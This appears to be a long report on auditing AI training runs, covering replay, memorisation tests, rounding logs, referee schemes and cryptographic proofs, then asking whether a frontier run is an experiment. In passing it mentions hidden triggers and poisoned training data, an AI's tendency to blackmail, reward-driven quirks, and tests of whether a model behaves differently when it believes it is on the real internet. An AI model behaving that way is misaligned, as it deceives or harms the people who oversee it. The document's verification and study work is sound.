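Choi and colleagues make forgery harder by restricting the developer's choice of random seed. The developer must calculate the seed from a hash of the whole dataset, plus a small random number of its own, and the seed then fixes the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character of the data would completely change the order, so a developer cannot easily start from a finished model and invent an innocuous dataset that leads to it. If engineers add data during the run, as Marin's did, they can calculate a new seed for each new dataset.

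### Looking for missing and added data

Choi and colleagues also found a cheaper check that needs no retraining. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on text d

where W is a checkpoint and the held-out texts are ones that the developer kept out of training. If the model really trained on d in a given segment, M should jump between the checkpoints before and after it. If the developer made up a checkpoint, the jump will usually be missing.

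The experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The jump was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. With a 1% sample of the texts, the new tests took about 1.3% of the computation used for training. At that rate, testing a run like Grok 4's would cost about $6 million, not including the cost of replaying any segments.

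The same test can estimate how much of the declared data a developer skipped. In an invented example, the auditor measures the jumps for held-out texts and finds the level that 10% of them fall below. Suppose that only 1% of the texts the model trained on fall below that level. If the developer skipped half of the declared texts, 5.5% of all the declared texts would fall below it, because the skipped half would behave like held-out texts. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 55%, an upper limit on the share skipped. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit separated complete segments from incomplete ones, even when only 5% of the data was missing.

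Added data is harder to find because the auditor cannot test for texts it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% programming code to one segment of web text, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and retraining the segment on the declared data confirmed the problem. A modest addition to a few segments would escape these checks, so Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden triggers. It might also miss the file of test questions in the mathematics case.

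### Recording how the chips round

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by making different types of chip produce the same weights. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each operation. Differences between chips start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. It fails when the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

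The developer therefore logs which way it rounded each number near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. The log marks all other numbers for normal rounding, because copying every choice would cause new errors. If the developer's chip gets 1.9999 and rounds up to 2, an auditor whose chip gets 2.0001 and also rounds up will get 3.

With this log, training runs on three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights. The researchers trained an image network with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Because the weights match exactly, the developer and auditor can compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. Searching a million checkpoints takes about 20 comparisons,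 and a judge then has to examine only one short stretch of training.

Storage is the main drawback. For GPT-2, the log took 18 to 22 megabytes per training step. The researchers compare this with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step, over 140 times as much, but they used batches of only 512 tokens. The log grows with the number of tokens in a batch, while the saved weights stay the same size. Choi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model with about 490,000 tokens per batch. At that size, the log would take roughly 17 gigabytes per step, about six times as much as the weights.

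The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections from the log per step, less than one in every ten million recorded choices, but nobody knows in advance which choices will matter. Srivastava and colleagues left training on many chips at once to future work.

A dishonest developer might try to influence the model by choosing how to round. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the developer little power, because every model it could produce would still come from the declared recipe. In their tests, differences between chips changed the model much less than a new data order did. That gap may be smaller in longer runs. In Chang and colleagues' pretraining experiment, a rerun with the same seed ended almost as far from the original as a run with a different seed.

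### Two trainers and a referee

A customer can hire two companies to train the same model and compare the results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the customer gets the right model as long as at least one of the companies is honest. Most of the researchers work for Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the method because it wants to combine computing power from many untrusted providers.

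If the two results differ, a referee asks both companies for hashes of their checkpoints and finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The companies rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the last matching one, saving more checkpoints, and repeat this until a single step is in dispute. They then compare hashes of every operation in that step. The referee has to recalculate only the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the companies repeat less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute.

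The system requires honest companies to get identical results, so *Verde* includes software that adds numbers in the same order on every chip. The software increased training time by 67% for a model with a billion weights on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip, and by 374% on an older, weaker chip. It worked only on single chips and with 32-bit numbers.

For a frontier model, the bigger obstacle is that two companies have to train it. If each run took 67% longer, the two would use 3.3 times as much chip time as one ordinary run. A developer willing to use that much chip time could already have done a statistical repeat.

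In a related practice called reproducible builds, programmers set up the process that turns source code into a working program so that anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same file. If someone has tampered with the official copy, it will differ from the rebuilt one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* proposes the same for AI models. Developers would publish every input to a run, including the exact data and the chip set-up, and independent organisations would rebuild the models and publish their hashes. Where exact repetition is impossible, the developer would state in advance how much difference is acceptable and how to test for it.

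This requires more than publishing a model openly. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework ranks models by how much their developers release, and its highest class requires the raw data, checkpoints and logs. Even these do not guarantee that someone else can produce the same weights. The paper also accepts that requiring developers to rebuild a trillion-weight model is unrealistic at 2026 prices. It suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild samples of larger runs. Deterministic software such as DeepSeek's would make those samples easier to check.

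### Checking the run as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer does most of the verification work. A checking program runs alongside the training software and records every update to the weights. It multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes the result. It also hashes the training data and adds each record to a signed chain, so nobody can alter an earlier entry without breaking the later ones. For a random 1% of updates, the program repeats the calculation and checks that the developer used the declared data and method.

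The sampling formula applies here too. The program has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one falsified update if the developer falsified 300, but only about a 10% chance if the developer falsified ten. Liu and Sharma report that the system almost always caught both added and omitted data at the levels earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model.

They tested the system on models with 100 million to two billion weights. At the largest size, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. These measurements come from runs on two chips, far fewer than a frontier run uses, where the program could do some of its checking while the chips exchanged data.

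The main weakness is that the checking program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot copy or imitate it. They also describe a version that relies on cryptographic proofs instead, but it would be slower.

An outsider can use the finished record to check whether a particular text was in the training data. This could settle whether the developer trained on questions from the reasoning test, but only if the wording was the same, because a paraphrased question would have a different hash. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the model completed most of a set of texts that did not appear in exactly that form in its training data, so an exact search could miss data that affected the model.

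### Proving the training mathematically

All of these methods require the auditor to see confidential material or trust a program on the developer's machines. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both. It is mathematical evidence that a computer performed a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the numbers involved. Existing proofs of training cover the whole process, from the data and random seed to the finished model, according to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025).

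Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as running the calculation itself. For a run like Grok 4's, that would be about $5 trillion. Kaizen, one of the more practical systems, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small image network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

Researchers have made proofs faster to generate by limiting what they cover. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights. Proving each step took about 17 to 31 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second.

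Another system, ZkAudit, lets an auditor ask questions about hidden data. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The auditor can later request the result of any calculation on the data or the model. In the mathematics case, the auditor could request a count of the test questions that appear in the data without seeing the rest of the data.

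*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs and leaves out the training steps. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves what loss the model reaches on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the texts. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from measurements of separate parts, and the proof uses a rounded copy of the weights.

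The researchers call this a proof of training, but it proves only a test result. The proof takes the same amount of computation however long the run was, because it contains nothing about the run. A developer could prove that its model does well on mathematics without showing that the model was ever trained on the declared mathematics data.

The table shows how far each approach has come.

| Approach | Largest language model tested | Reported cost | Main obstacle at frontier scale |
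|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training computation | Small additions escape, and replays need a tolerance |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 20–40% more time for the developer, 30–70% for the auditor | Very large logs, and no support for many chips |
| Two trainers and a referee (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion trained, 8 billion fine-tuned | Two full runs, each 67% slower on an A100 | Someone must pay for the second run |
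| Checking during the run (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | The auditor must trust a program on the developer's machines |
| Proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main calculations | It says nothing about how the developer trained the model |

### What a truthful transcript can leave out

A replay shows that the recorded code and data produced the recorded weights, but not that the code did what the developer intended. It would not have revealed Hugging Face's faulty random seeds, because an auditor running the same code would have reproduced the fault. It might also have missed Anthropic's grading error if the transcript kept only the final rewards and not the inputs to the reward software.

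Reinforcement learning is difficult to audit in other ways. Choi and colleagues protect against invented datasets by requiring the developer to fix the data in advance, which is impossible when the model writes its own training examples. An auditor could treat the saved answers as ordinary data and replay the updates, but this would not show that the model wrote those answers or that the developer kept all of them. To check that, the auditor would have to generate the answers again, which requires the kind of exact replay that Xin and colleagues report.

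The transcript of a finished model also omits models that the developer discarded. A developer could train ten models with different seeds, keep the one with the best reasoning score and submit an accurate transcript of that run. Choi and colleagues deliberately allow this in their scheme, because developers have good reasons to try several seeds. An auditor who wanted to know how much luck had contributed would need a list of all ten runs, as well as any discarded branches like those in K2-Horizon's largest run.

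To find undeclared runs, an auditor has to monitor the computers as well as inspect the files. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record traffic on a data centre's network. Inspectors would then recalculate random samples of the recorded work on machines with no outside connection. The paper suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could replace this method if they mature. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes the simpler check of whether the work is split into separate compartments. It argues that answering users' requests naturally splits this way but frontier training cannot, so an inspector could rule out secret training without learning what the computers were doing.

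### What laws and developers' promises require

Governments currently require much less than this. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training process, their main design choices, the data and its origins, and the computation used. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risks, must also test those models and report serious incidents.

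Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and further information, evaluate a model itself, and ask for technical access, including source code. These powers might be enough to obtain checkpoints or logs in a particular investigation. But the Act does not require developers to save the checkpoints needed for a replay, or require anyone to rerun part of the training. An official who asked for the checkpoints two years later might find that the developer had deleted them, as Marin did with most of its intermediate checkpoints.

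Even the amount of computation used in a training run is hard to check. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that rules based on training computation depend on developers' own reports, because regulators have no technical way to verify them. A developer just above a threshold could claim to be just below it. A verified transcript would expose a false figure for the declared run, since the model's size and the number of tokens largely determine the computation.

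In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to having them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could collect hashes during a run, before the developer had any reason to rewrite the records. How much they could verify would depend on their access to checkpoints and to enough computing power to replay some of the steps.

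Confidentiality is a serious obstacle, because Choi and colleagues' method requires the auditor to see the data, code and weights. They suggest giving the auditor only hashes at first and running the replays on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which both sides could inspect the verification code, so each could see in advance what information it would reveal.

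### Testing the finished model instead

A regulator could reasonably ask why an auditor needs to verify the training run at all. People use the finished model, and an auditor can test it thousands of times. Even with a perfect transcript of the run, the auditor would not know how the model behaves. Testing the model is a cheaper and more direct way to find out whether it can solve mathematics problems or usually refuses dangerous requests.

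Tests are less informative when the behaviour is rare. If a model does something harmful in one in a million conversations, an auditor needs about three million random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Behaviour tied to a secret trigger may never appear. Choi and colleagues give this as a reason to check the training data, since an auditor who knows what is in it can decide what to test.

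How a model was trained also affects what its test results mean. Two models might both score 80% on a reasoning test, one because it reasons well and the other because it saw the questions during training. An auditor can't tell which is which from the scores alone, though testing both models on new questions can help. A harmless-looking chain of thought is just as ambiguous, and a record of whether graders could read the model's chains of thought during training would help an auditor decide how much to trust it.

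The auditor also cannot confirm from testing alone how much computation the developer used, which data it had permission to use, or whether it followed its announced safety procedures, because two quite different runs can produce models that pass the same tests.

Neither testing nor replay explains why the model behaves as it does. In OpenAI's goblin case, an auditor could have confirmed that the Nerdy reward existed and gave creature words higher scores, but not how often the model would have mentioned goblins without it. In the mathematics case, a verified transcript establishes that the model trained on the declared data and gives the auditor trustworthy checkpoints. The auditor could then train two branches from the same checkpoint, one with more mathematics and one without, instead of relying on the developer's own comparison.

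## Whether a training run is an experiment

An auditor who trained two branches from one checkpoint, one with extra mathematics data and one without, would be running an experiment by almost anyone's definition. Whether the original run was an experiment is less clear. The developer followed a plan and did not know how the model would turn out, but it trained only one model, and its engineers changed the settings during the run.

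If the run was an experiment, its result seems to support a general claim, for example that mathematics data improves reasoning. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about when an unrepeated event can support such a claim.

### What philosophers ask of an experiment

Karl Popper wrote in 1959 that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". He worried that an effect nobody can reproduce may have been a coincidence. Leonelli (2018) quotes the line in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, while arguing against reproducibility as a general test of good research. Taken literally, Popper's sentence would mean that no frontier run matters to science. A developer could answer that the effect of training on mathematics data, for example, may be reproducible even if the model's weights are not, but testing this would require more runs.

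Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, gives a fuller account of laboratory practice. To test whether copper expands when heated, for example, researchers heat a piece and measure it. If it fails to expand, they check the thermometer and try another sample, in case something else hid the effect. If it expands, they still change the other conditions, and eventually remove the heat, in case something else produced the effect. On this account, researchers test a hypothesis through the whole series of trials, designing each in light of earlier ones. A frontier run with added mathematics would be one trial in such a series. However, Cleland is describing an ideal, and deliberately leaves aside experiments that practical limits prevent researchers from repeating.

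In *Replicability of Experiment*, Norton (2015) argues that no general rule connects repetition with truth. Successful repetition is usually good evidence, but how good depends on two kinds of background facts. The first kind makes it plausible that the cause could produce the effect and that the measurement would show it. The second kind rules out other sources of the same result. Repeating an experiment tests only some facts of the second kind.

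Norton's cases show how repetition can mislead. In 1925 the physicist Dayton Miller, using an improved version of a famous apparatus, measured an "ether wind" of 10 kilometres per second, which contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. Einstein suspected small temperature differences in the apparatus, and a 1955 reanalysis supported him. Two randomised trials found that heart patients recovered better when strangers prayed for them. Sceptics were not persuaded because they saw no reason to expect divine help to affect recovery statistics.

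A training run can go wrong in the way Miller's apparatus did. If the training data contain the answers to a reasoning test, an exact repeat will only reproduce the inflated score.

*Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, a reply to Norton, objects that scientists also use replication to decide which background facts to trust. In AI research, for example, Madaan and colleagues trained ten seven-billion-weight models of the same kind and so found roughly how much their school mathematics scores vary by chance. Anyone who uses that figure to interpret a single new run is relying on those repeated runs.

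Edouard Machery proposes a more exact definition in *What Is a Replication?* (2020). Some parts of an experiment are what the researcher wants to study, and others are a sample from a larger group. In a psychology study, the participants usually stand in for people in general. For Machery, a replication repeats the experiment with a new sample of such parts to find out how reliable the original result was.

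Under this definition, a training run with a new seed would be a replication whenever the seed is treated as a sample from all the seeds the developer might have used. A bit-exact repeat would not count, even if it is useful to an auditor, because it draws no new sample. A second laboratory's run would count only if the original claim was about many recipes, with the first recipe as one example. If the claim was about that particular recipe, the second laboratory has done a different experiment. Machery thinks the usual notion of a conceptual replication confuses these cases.

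Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, calls Machery's proposal a misleading "semantic shift" and defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replication. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that it allows too few generalisations from a replication. That objection matters more for AI, because developers nearly always want to apply a result to the next model, whose recipe nobody has yet sampled.

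Leonelli argues that standards should depend on how much researchers can control. Computer scientists expect the same data and code to give the same output. Clinical researchers expect similar patterns, but not identical numbers. Biologists who work with specially bred laboratory animals expect some surprises, and a different result can alert them to a condition they had overlooked. When samples are rare and perishable, the data may be valuable because nobody can collect them again.

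A training run does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is a computation, so the strictest standard should apply, and it can if the software is deterministic. Otherwise, a run is more like a laboratory animal, which is bred to a specification but is still somewhat unpredictable.

### The run as production

Many people would say that a frontier training run is not an experiment, just as a shipyard that builds a ferry with a new hull is not running an experiment on hull shapes. The developer picks the recipe it expects to work best and changes nothing just to see what happens. When the loss jumps, the engineers intervene to save the model, whereas someone studying such jumps might let one run its course. The developer ends up with a model to sell but no second model to compare it with.

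Some terms used in AI research fit this view. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget separates scaling experiments from the final training runs for released models. König and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as training many models with a change and many without it. Bordt and Pawelczyk use "experiment" more loosely. The subtitle of their paper, *Train Once, Answer All*, refers to many pretraining experiments for the cost of one, which suggests that a whole run normally counts as an experiment. But their ten experiments were planned changes within a run, and they also trained a comparison model.

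Researchers have also argued about whether machine learning as a whole is closer to science or engineering. In 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, told a leading conference that the field had become alchemy, because people used methods that worked without knowing why. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that engineers had often built things, such as the telescope and the steam engine, before anyone understood them. This is a fair defence of building models that nobody can yet explain, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of why a model works.

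Developers' intentions do not determine what a result can be evidence for, even though the production view describes those intentions correctly. Cleland recounts how Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity after leaving a photographic plate in a drawer with uranium salts. He had not planned a test, but the image on the plate was still evidence of something new.

A run also allows a comparison of sorts, because the developer can test the model before training, when its weights are random, and again afterwards. Suppose it solves none of 1,000 mathematics problems before training and 900 afterwards. Random weights do not gain mathematical ability without training, and luck could not explain 900 correct answers, provided that the problems need worked answers and were not in the training data. In Norton's terms, the background facts are favourable enough for one run to show that training produced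 the ability.

By the same reasoning, a single successful run shows that a recipe can work, just as the first powered flight showed that powered flight was possible. If one model trained without any mathematics textbooks reasons well, then such textbooks are not necessary for a model to reason well.

But comparing the trained model with random weights measures the effect of all the training at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the mathematics, the web pages or the learning rate. One run is enough for a developer to claim that "training taught the model mathematics". To claim that "the new mathematics data added 3 points", the developer also needs to know what the score would have been without that data.

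### The run as a test of a forecast

Scientists can learn a great deal from a single observation if they commit to a prediction beforehand. Before a large run, a developer can train small models, fit a scaling law and predict the large model's loss. The run might then prove the prediction wrong. On this view, the run needs no control group because its result is compared with the prediction.

The eclipse of May 1919 is the classic example. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun's gravity would shift the apparent position of a star at its edge by 1.75 seconds of arc, while a calculation based on Newton's physics gave about half that, 0.87. British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe. Their two main results were 1.98 and 1.61, both closer to Einstein's figure. It was clear in advance that a result near 0.87 would count against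 Einstein's theory.

A similar argument could support the mathematics claim. Imagine that small models lead a developer to expect a reasoning score of 63 if the mathematics data helps and 60 if it makes no difference. The large model scores 63. Suppose that errors in the forecast and luck in the run together have a standard deviation of 2 points, and follow a bell curve. The score is then more probable if the data helps, by a factor of

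exp[(63 − 60)² / (2 × 2²)] ≈ 3.1

That is modest support. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the factor would be about 90. So one run can be strong evidence for a small effect, but only if the developer can forecast very precisely and knows how large its forecast errors usually are. Nobody has measured how much of the forecast error at frontier scale is due to luck.

The calculation also assumes that the developer specified both predictions before seeing the score. If the developer had predicted only that the model would "improve on reasoning", a score of 60 might also have satisfied the prediction. A useful forecast specifies which measure it covers, how far the result may differ from the predicted value, and which decisions about the run would void the forecast.

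OpenAI's early forecast of GPT-4's loss met part of this standard. The company also predicted GPT-4's scores on groups of programming problems, and reported that the model did worse than expected on the easiest group. But OpenAI published the predictions in the same report as the results, so outsiders cannot know whether other forecasts failed, or how large a miss OpenAI would have called a failure.

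Developers can fix this without revealing trade secrets. A company could write down its forecast and the acceptable error, publish a hash of the document before the run, and release the document afterwards. Choi and colleagues use the same method to stop developers from rewriting training records. The company would also have to publish a hash of every forecast and later release all the forecasts, since otherwise it could keep the failures private.

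Even an honest forecast is hard to refute, because it depends on many assumptions besides the hypothesis being tested. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, gives the example of Uranus, which did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, suspected an unknown planet, and found Neptune. Hugging Face reasoned similarly when SmolLM3's low scores led it to suspect a fault in its software.

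The astronomers then tested their suspicion separately by looking for the planet with a telescope, and Hugging Face tested its own by training small models with and without the suspected software. If a developer blames an unlucky seed and runs no such test, it protects its forecast but learns nothing.

Steering a run makes its forecast even harder to test. If engineers lower the learning rate or restart the run whenever the loss rises above the predicted curve, they may bring the loss back to the curve themselves. A good final result then shows that the recipe and the engineers together could reach the forecast, but it is weaker evidence that the scaling law describes what the recipe does unaided. The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could not change the positions of the stars, though they could discard a blurred photograph, and they did set aside one set of plates from Sobral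 that gave a figure near Newton's.

### The run as a historical event

Geologists cannot repeat the extinction of the dinosaurs, but most are confident that an asteroid caused it. Cleland argues that such work is as rational as laboratory science but relies on a different kind of reasoning. Experimenters usually study regularities, such as what copper does when heated. Historical scientists propose several explanations for a particular event and search for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others.

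In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that a thin layer of rock from the time the dinosaurs died out contained about ten parts per billion of iridium, compared with a normal level of about 0.3. Iridium is more common deep inside the Earth and in asteroids, so volcanoes and an impact both remained possible causes. Geologists then found large amounts of shocked quartz in the same layer. On Earth, shocked quartz occurs only at impact craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, so the discovery convinced most geologists that an asteroid had struck.

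Palaeontologists still wanted evidence that the impact had caused the extinction. Peter Ward provided some with a detailed study of fossil ammonites, shelled sea creatures that left far more remains than dinosaurs did. His study indicated that the extinctions were rapid and worldwide.

An investigator of a training run at first seems much better off than a geologist. Geologists have no minute-by-minute record of the end of the Cretaceous, while a developer can have the training data in order, the loss at every step and copies of the weights from many stages. The mathematics question about one particular model is also a historical question. Cleland argues in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that historical hypotheses are accepted or rejected mainly on how well they explain the evidence, so the lack of a forecast would not count against an explanation found afterwards.

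Developers' investigations already follow this pattern, and they can also stop halfway. In the goblin case, OpenAI found a reward that favoured creature words, which is like showing that the asteroid struck. It did not show how common the words would have been without that reward, which would be like showing that the asteroid caused the extinction.

Cleland explains the success of historical science by what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually leaves many separate traces, and a few of them are enough to reveal it. A burglar would have to remove the footprints, fingerprints and flakes of skin one by one to hide a burglary that a single decision would have prevented.

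Training fits this picture only in part. A large change, such as a new optimizer, leaves traces in the loss, the logs and the checkpoints. But in Summers and Dinneen's small networks, altering a single bit at the start changed many of the predictions. If a rounding difference has the same effect in a large run, anyone examining the finished weights is unlikely to find out which addition caused it, because the effect spreads through all the weights and mixes with the effects of everything else.

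The records of a training run are also fragile. A developer's logs and checkpoints are stored on disks that one company controls and can erase within hours, whereas footprints and ash are scattered across the landscape.

The strength of a smoking gun also depends on how well the alternative explanations are known. Cleland gives the example of ALH84001, a meteorite from Mars containing tiny magnetic crystals of a shape and purity then known only from bacteria. The researchers who found the crystals called them a smoking gun for life on Mars. Most scientists remained unconvinced, because someone might still discover a way for such crystals to form without life, and years of further study had produced no second trace as hard to explain. Attributing a model's behaviour to one striking reward or dataset carries the same risk, particularly if nobody has looked closely at other possible causes.

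The causes of small effects are the hardest to identify. Shocked quartz is evidence of an asteroid impact because volcanoes do not make it in the quantities found. A gain of 3 points on a reasoning test does not point to a single cause in this way. Mathematics data, a lucky seed and a better learning rate could each produce it, and all three would appear in the logs.

Unlike geologists, however, investigators of a run can go back to a checkpoint and rerun part of the past. Cleland warns that computer simulations cannot replace experiments on past events, since a simulation contains only the conditions that its makers thought of. Early simulations of a frozen Earth, for example, suggested that the ice would never melt, because the modellers had forgotten that volcanoes would continue to release carbon dioxide. This objection does not apply to a bit-exact replay of training, because training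 was itself a computation and the replay repeats it with nothing left out.

The warning does apply to small models that developers train as stand-ins. In 1953 Stanley Miller passed electric sparks through a mixture of gases and produced amino acids, some of the building blocks of life. His result showed that such molecules could form this way, but not that life began this way, and most scientists later concluded that Earth's early atmosphere was different from his mixture. Similarly, Anthropic's experiments with stories about well-behaved AI provide evidence about what can change a tendency to blackmail, but not about where Claude's tendency came from.

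Investigators who replay training from a checkpoint with one thing changed are experimenting as well as reasoning from traces. Cleland allows for such mixtures, since scientists' methods depend on what they can manipulate. Investigators can test what would happen after the first saved checkpoint, but they have to infer what happened before it from traces.

### The finished model as the thing to experiment on

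Another answer is that training only builds the apparatus, and the experiments begin afterwards. Anyone with the weights can make perfect copies, start each one from exactly the same state, give them prompts that differ in one detail, and repeat the test thousands of times. Biologists have less control over laboratory mice, which differ from one another even when highly inbred and can remember earlier experiments.

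Such tests are experiments in Cleland's full sense. In its work on the 2026 hacking incidents, for example, Anthropic could vary the evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet while holding everything else constant, and then remove the evidence again. Researchers can also fine-tune a copy of a model or alter its internal workings, and keep the original for comparison.

Experiments on a trained model can settle many questions about what that model does. They become misleading when researchers treat a thousand tests of one model as tests of a thousand models, a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication. Weighing one mouse a thousand times gives a very accurate weight for that mouse, but hardly any information about how much the weights of mice of its breed vary.

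In Chang and colleagues' study of refusals, comparing one model per recipe often ranked two recipes in the wrong order, even with 64,240 responses from every model. More prompts would not have helped much, because most of the error came from differences between models trained with the same recipe.

Under Machery's definition, new prompts provide a replication of a claim about one model, because the prompts are the sample. If the claim is about a training recipe, the model is also part of the sample. A frontier developer has only one such model, and copying it does not add another to the sample.

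This view is therefore the most useful one for a regulator who wants to know whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and the least useful for a developer deciding what to put into the next training run. It also assumes access to the weights. An outsider who tests a model through a company's website cannot freeze the system around it, and may be unable to repeat a test after the company replaces the model.

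### Colliders, landers and eclipses

Defenders of frontier runs can point out that other sciences also depend on equipment that nobody can afford to build twice. There is only one Large Hadron Collider, for example, and physicists accept what they learn from it.

The Large Hadron Collider is a single machine, but its evidence comes from individual collisions. It produces up to about a billion proton collisions per second, and each is a new trial that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. Leonelli notes that having one central apparatus even helps, because it gives physicists a fixed setting in which to repeat experiments. A training run also has an enormous number of steps, but each step changes the model that enters the next, so the steps are not separate trials of the same model. The comparison with a collider works better for experiments such as Bordt and Pawelczyk's, in which individual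 documents can serve as trials as long as they do not interfere with each other.

The collider also has independent detectors. When physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, two teams, ATLAS and CMS, had each found it with separate equipment and analyses. Two institutes that test the same AI model offer a similar safeguard against errors in testing, but not against mistaking a lucky training run for a typical one, because both test the model that run produced. ATLAS and CMS also share a collider, but the mass of the Higgs boson does not depend on how the collider was built.

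A space mission is a closer comparison. In 1976 the two Viking landers tested Martian soil for microbes. In one experiment, described by Cleland, a lander added a nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon to a soil sample. Radioactive carbon dioxide appeared, as it would have with soil from Earth. Soil that had first been heated to 160°C for three hours did not react, which suggested that something living had caused the reaction. Several days later, the lander added more nutrients to the original sample. Microbes should have produced another burst of gas, but none came, and some of the earlier gas began to disappear.

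Nobody had expected this combination of results, and nobody could send up a new experiment to explain it. Most scientists came to favour a chemical reaction in the soil as the explanation, although two of the original investigators still believed they had found life. Cleland thinks it was naive to suppose that the designers could choose all the necessary controls before seeing any data.

The Viking story complicates the advice that developers should write down every decision in advance. A protocol prevents them from changing their criteria for success after seeing the results, but the most informative next test often depends on a surprise. Engineers who respond to a strange loss curve are acting as good experimenters do. But they usually don't keep the old version running beside the new one, so they can't compare the two to see whether the response worked.

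AI developers have one advantage over the Viking scientists, whose soil samples were permanently out of reach. A model and its checkpoints remain available for as long as someone keeps them. But Viking had two landers at two sites, and its experiments included heated samples as controls, whereas a frontier run normally has no duplicate and no control.

Like a training run that cannot be repeated, the 1919 eclipse gave astronomers only one chance to observe it. But they kept their photographic plates, and in 1979 researchers measured the Sobral plates again with modern equipment. The set that the original team had put aside now gave a result consistent with Einstein's prediction. AI researchers could re-examine training runs in the same way if developers kept the checkpoints instead of deleting them.

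An American expedition to Australia obtained a similar result, with better photographs, during the 1922 eclipse. The Sun had the same mass as in 1919, so both expeditions were measuring the same effect. By contrast, a developer has usually changed the architecture, the data and the size of the model by its next frontier run, and any of these changes could cause a different result.

### Disputes about words and disputes about evidence

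Some of the disagreement about whether frontier runs are experiments is about the definition of the word. Someone who counts any planned trial with an uncertain outcome as an experiment will include a frontier run, while someone who requires a controlled comparison will not, even if they agree about every fact. Which definition they use doesn't change the strength of the evidence that, for example, the mathematics data added 3 points.

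The argument over whether to call an exact repeat a "replication" is also mostly about wording, because the name does not change what the repeat can confirm.

Other disagreements would remain whatever words we chose. Norton's account of cold fusion gives an example. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. A panel advising the US Department of Energy listed five experiments that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not. Supporters later compiled long tables of successes. Both sides said that replication was the test of a real effect, but reached opposite conclusions.

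The underlying dispute about cold fusion was over nuclear physics. If known fusion reactions had produced the reported heat, they would have released about a billion times more neutrons than the chemists claimed to observe, enough to kill everyone in the room. The panel therefore thought an error in measuring the heat was more likely. Supporters thought fusion inside a metal might follow rules nobody had worked out yet. Further reports of heat could not resolve that disagreement.

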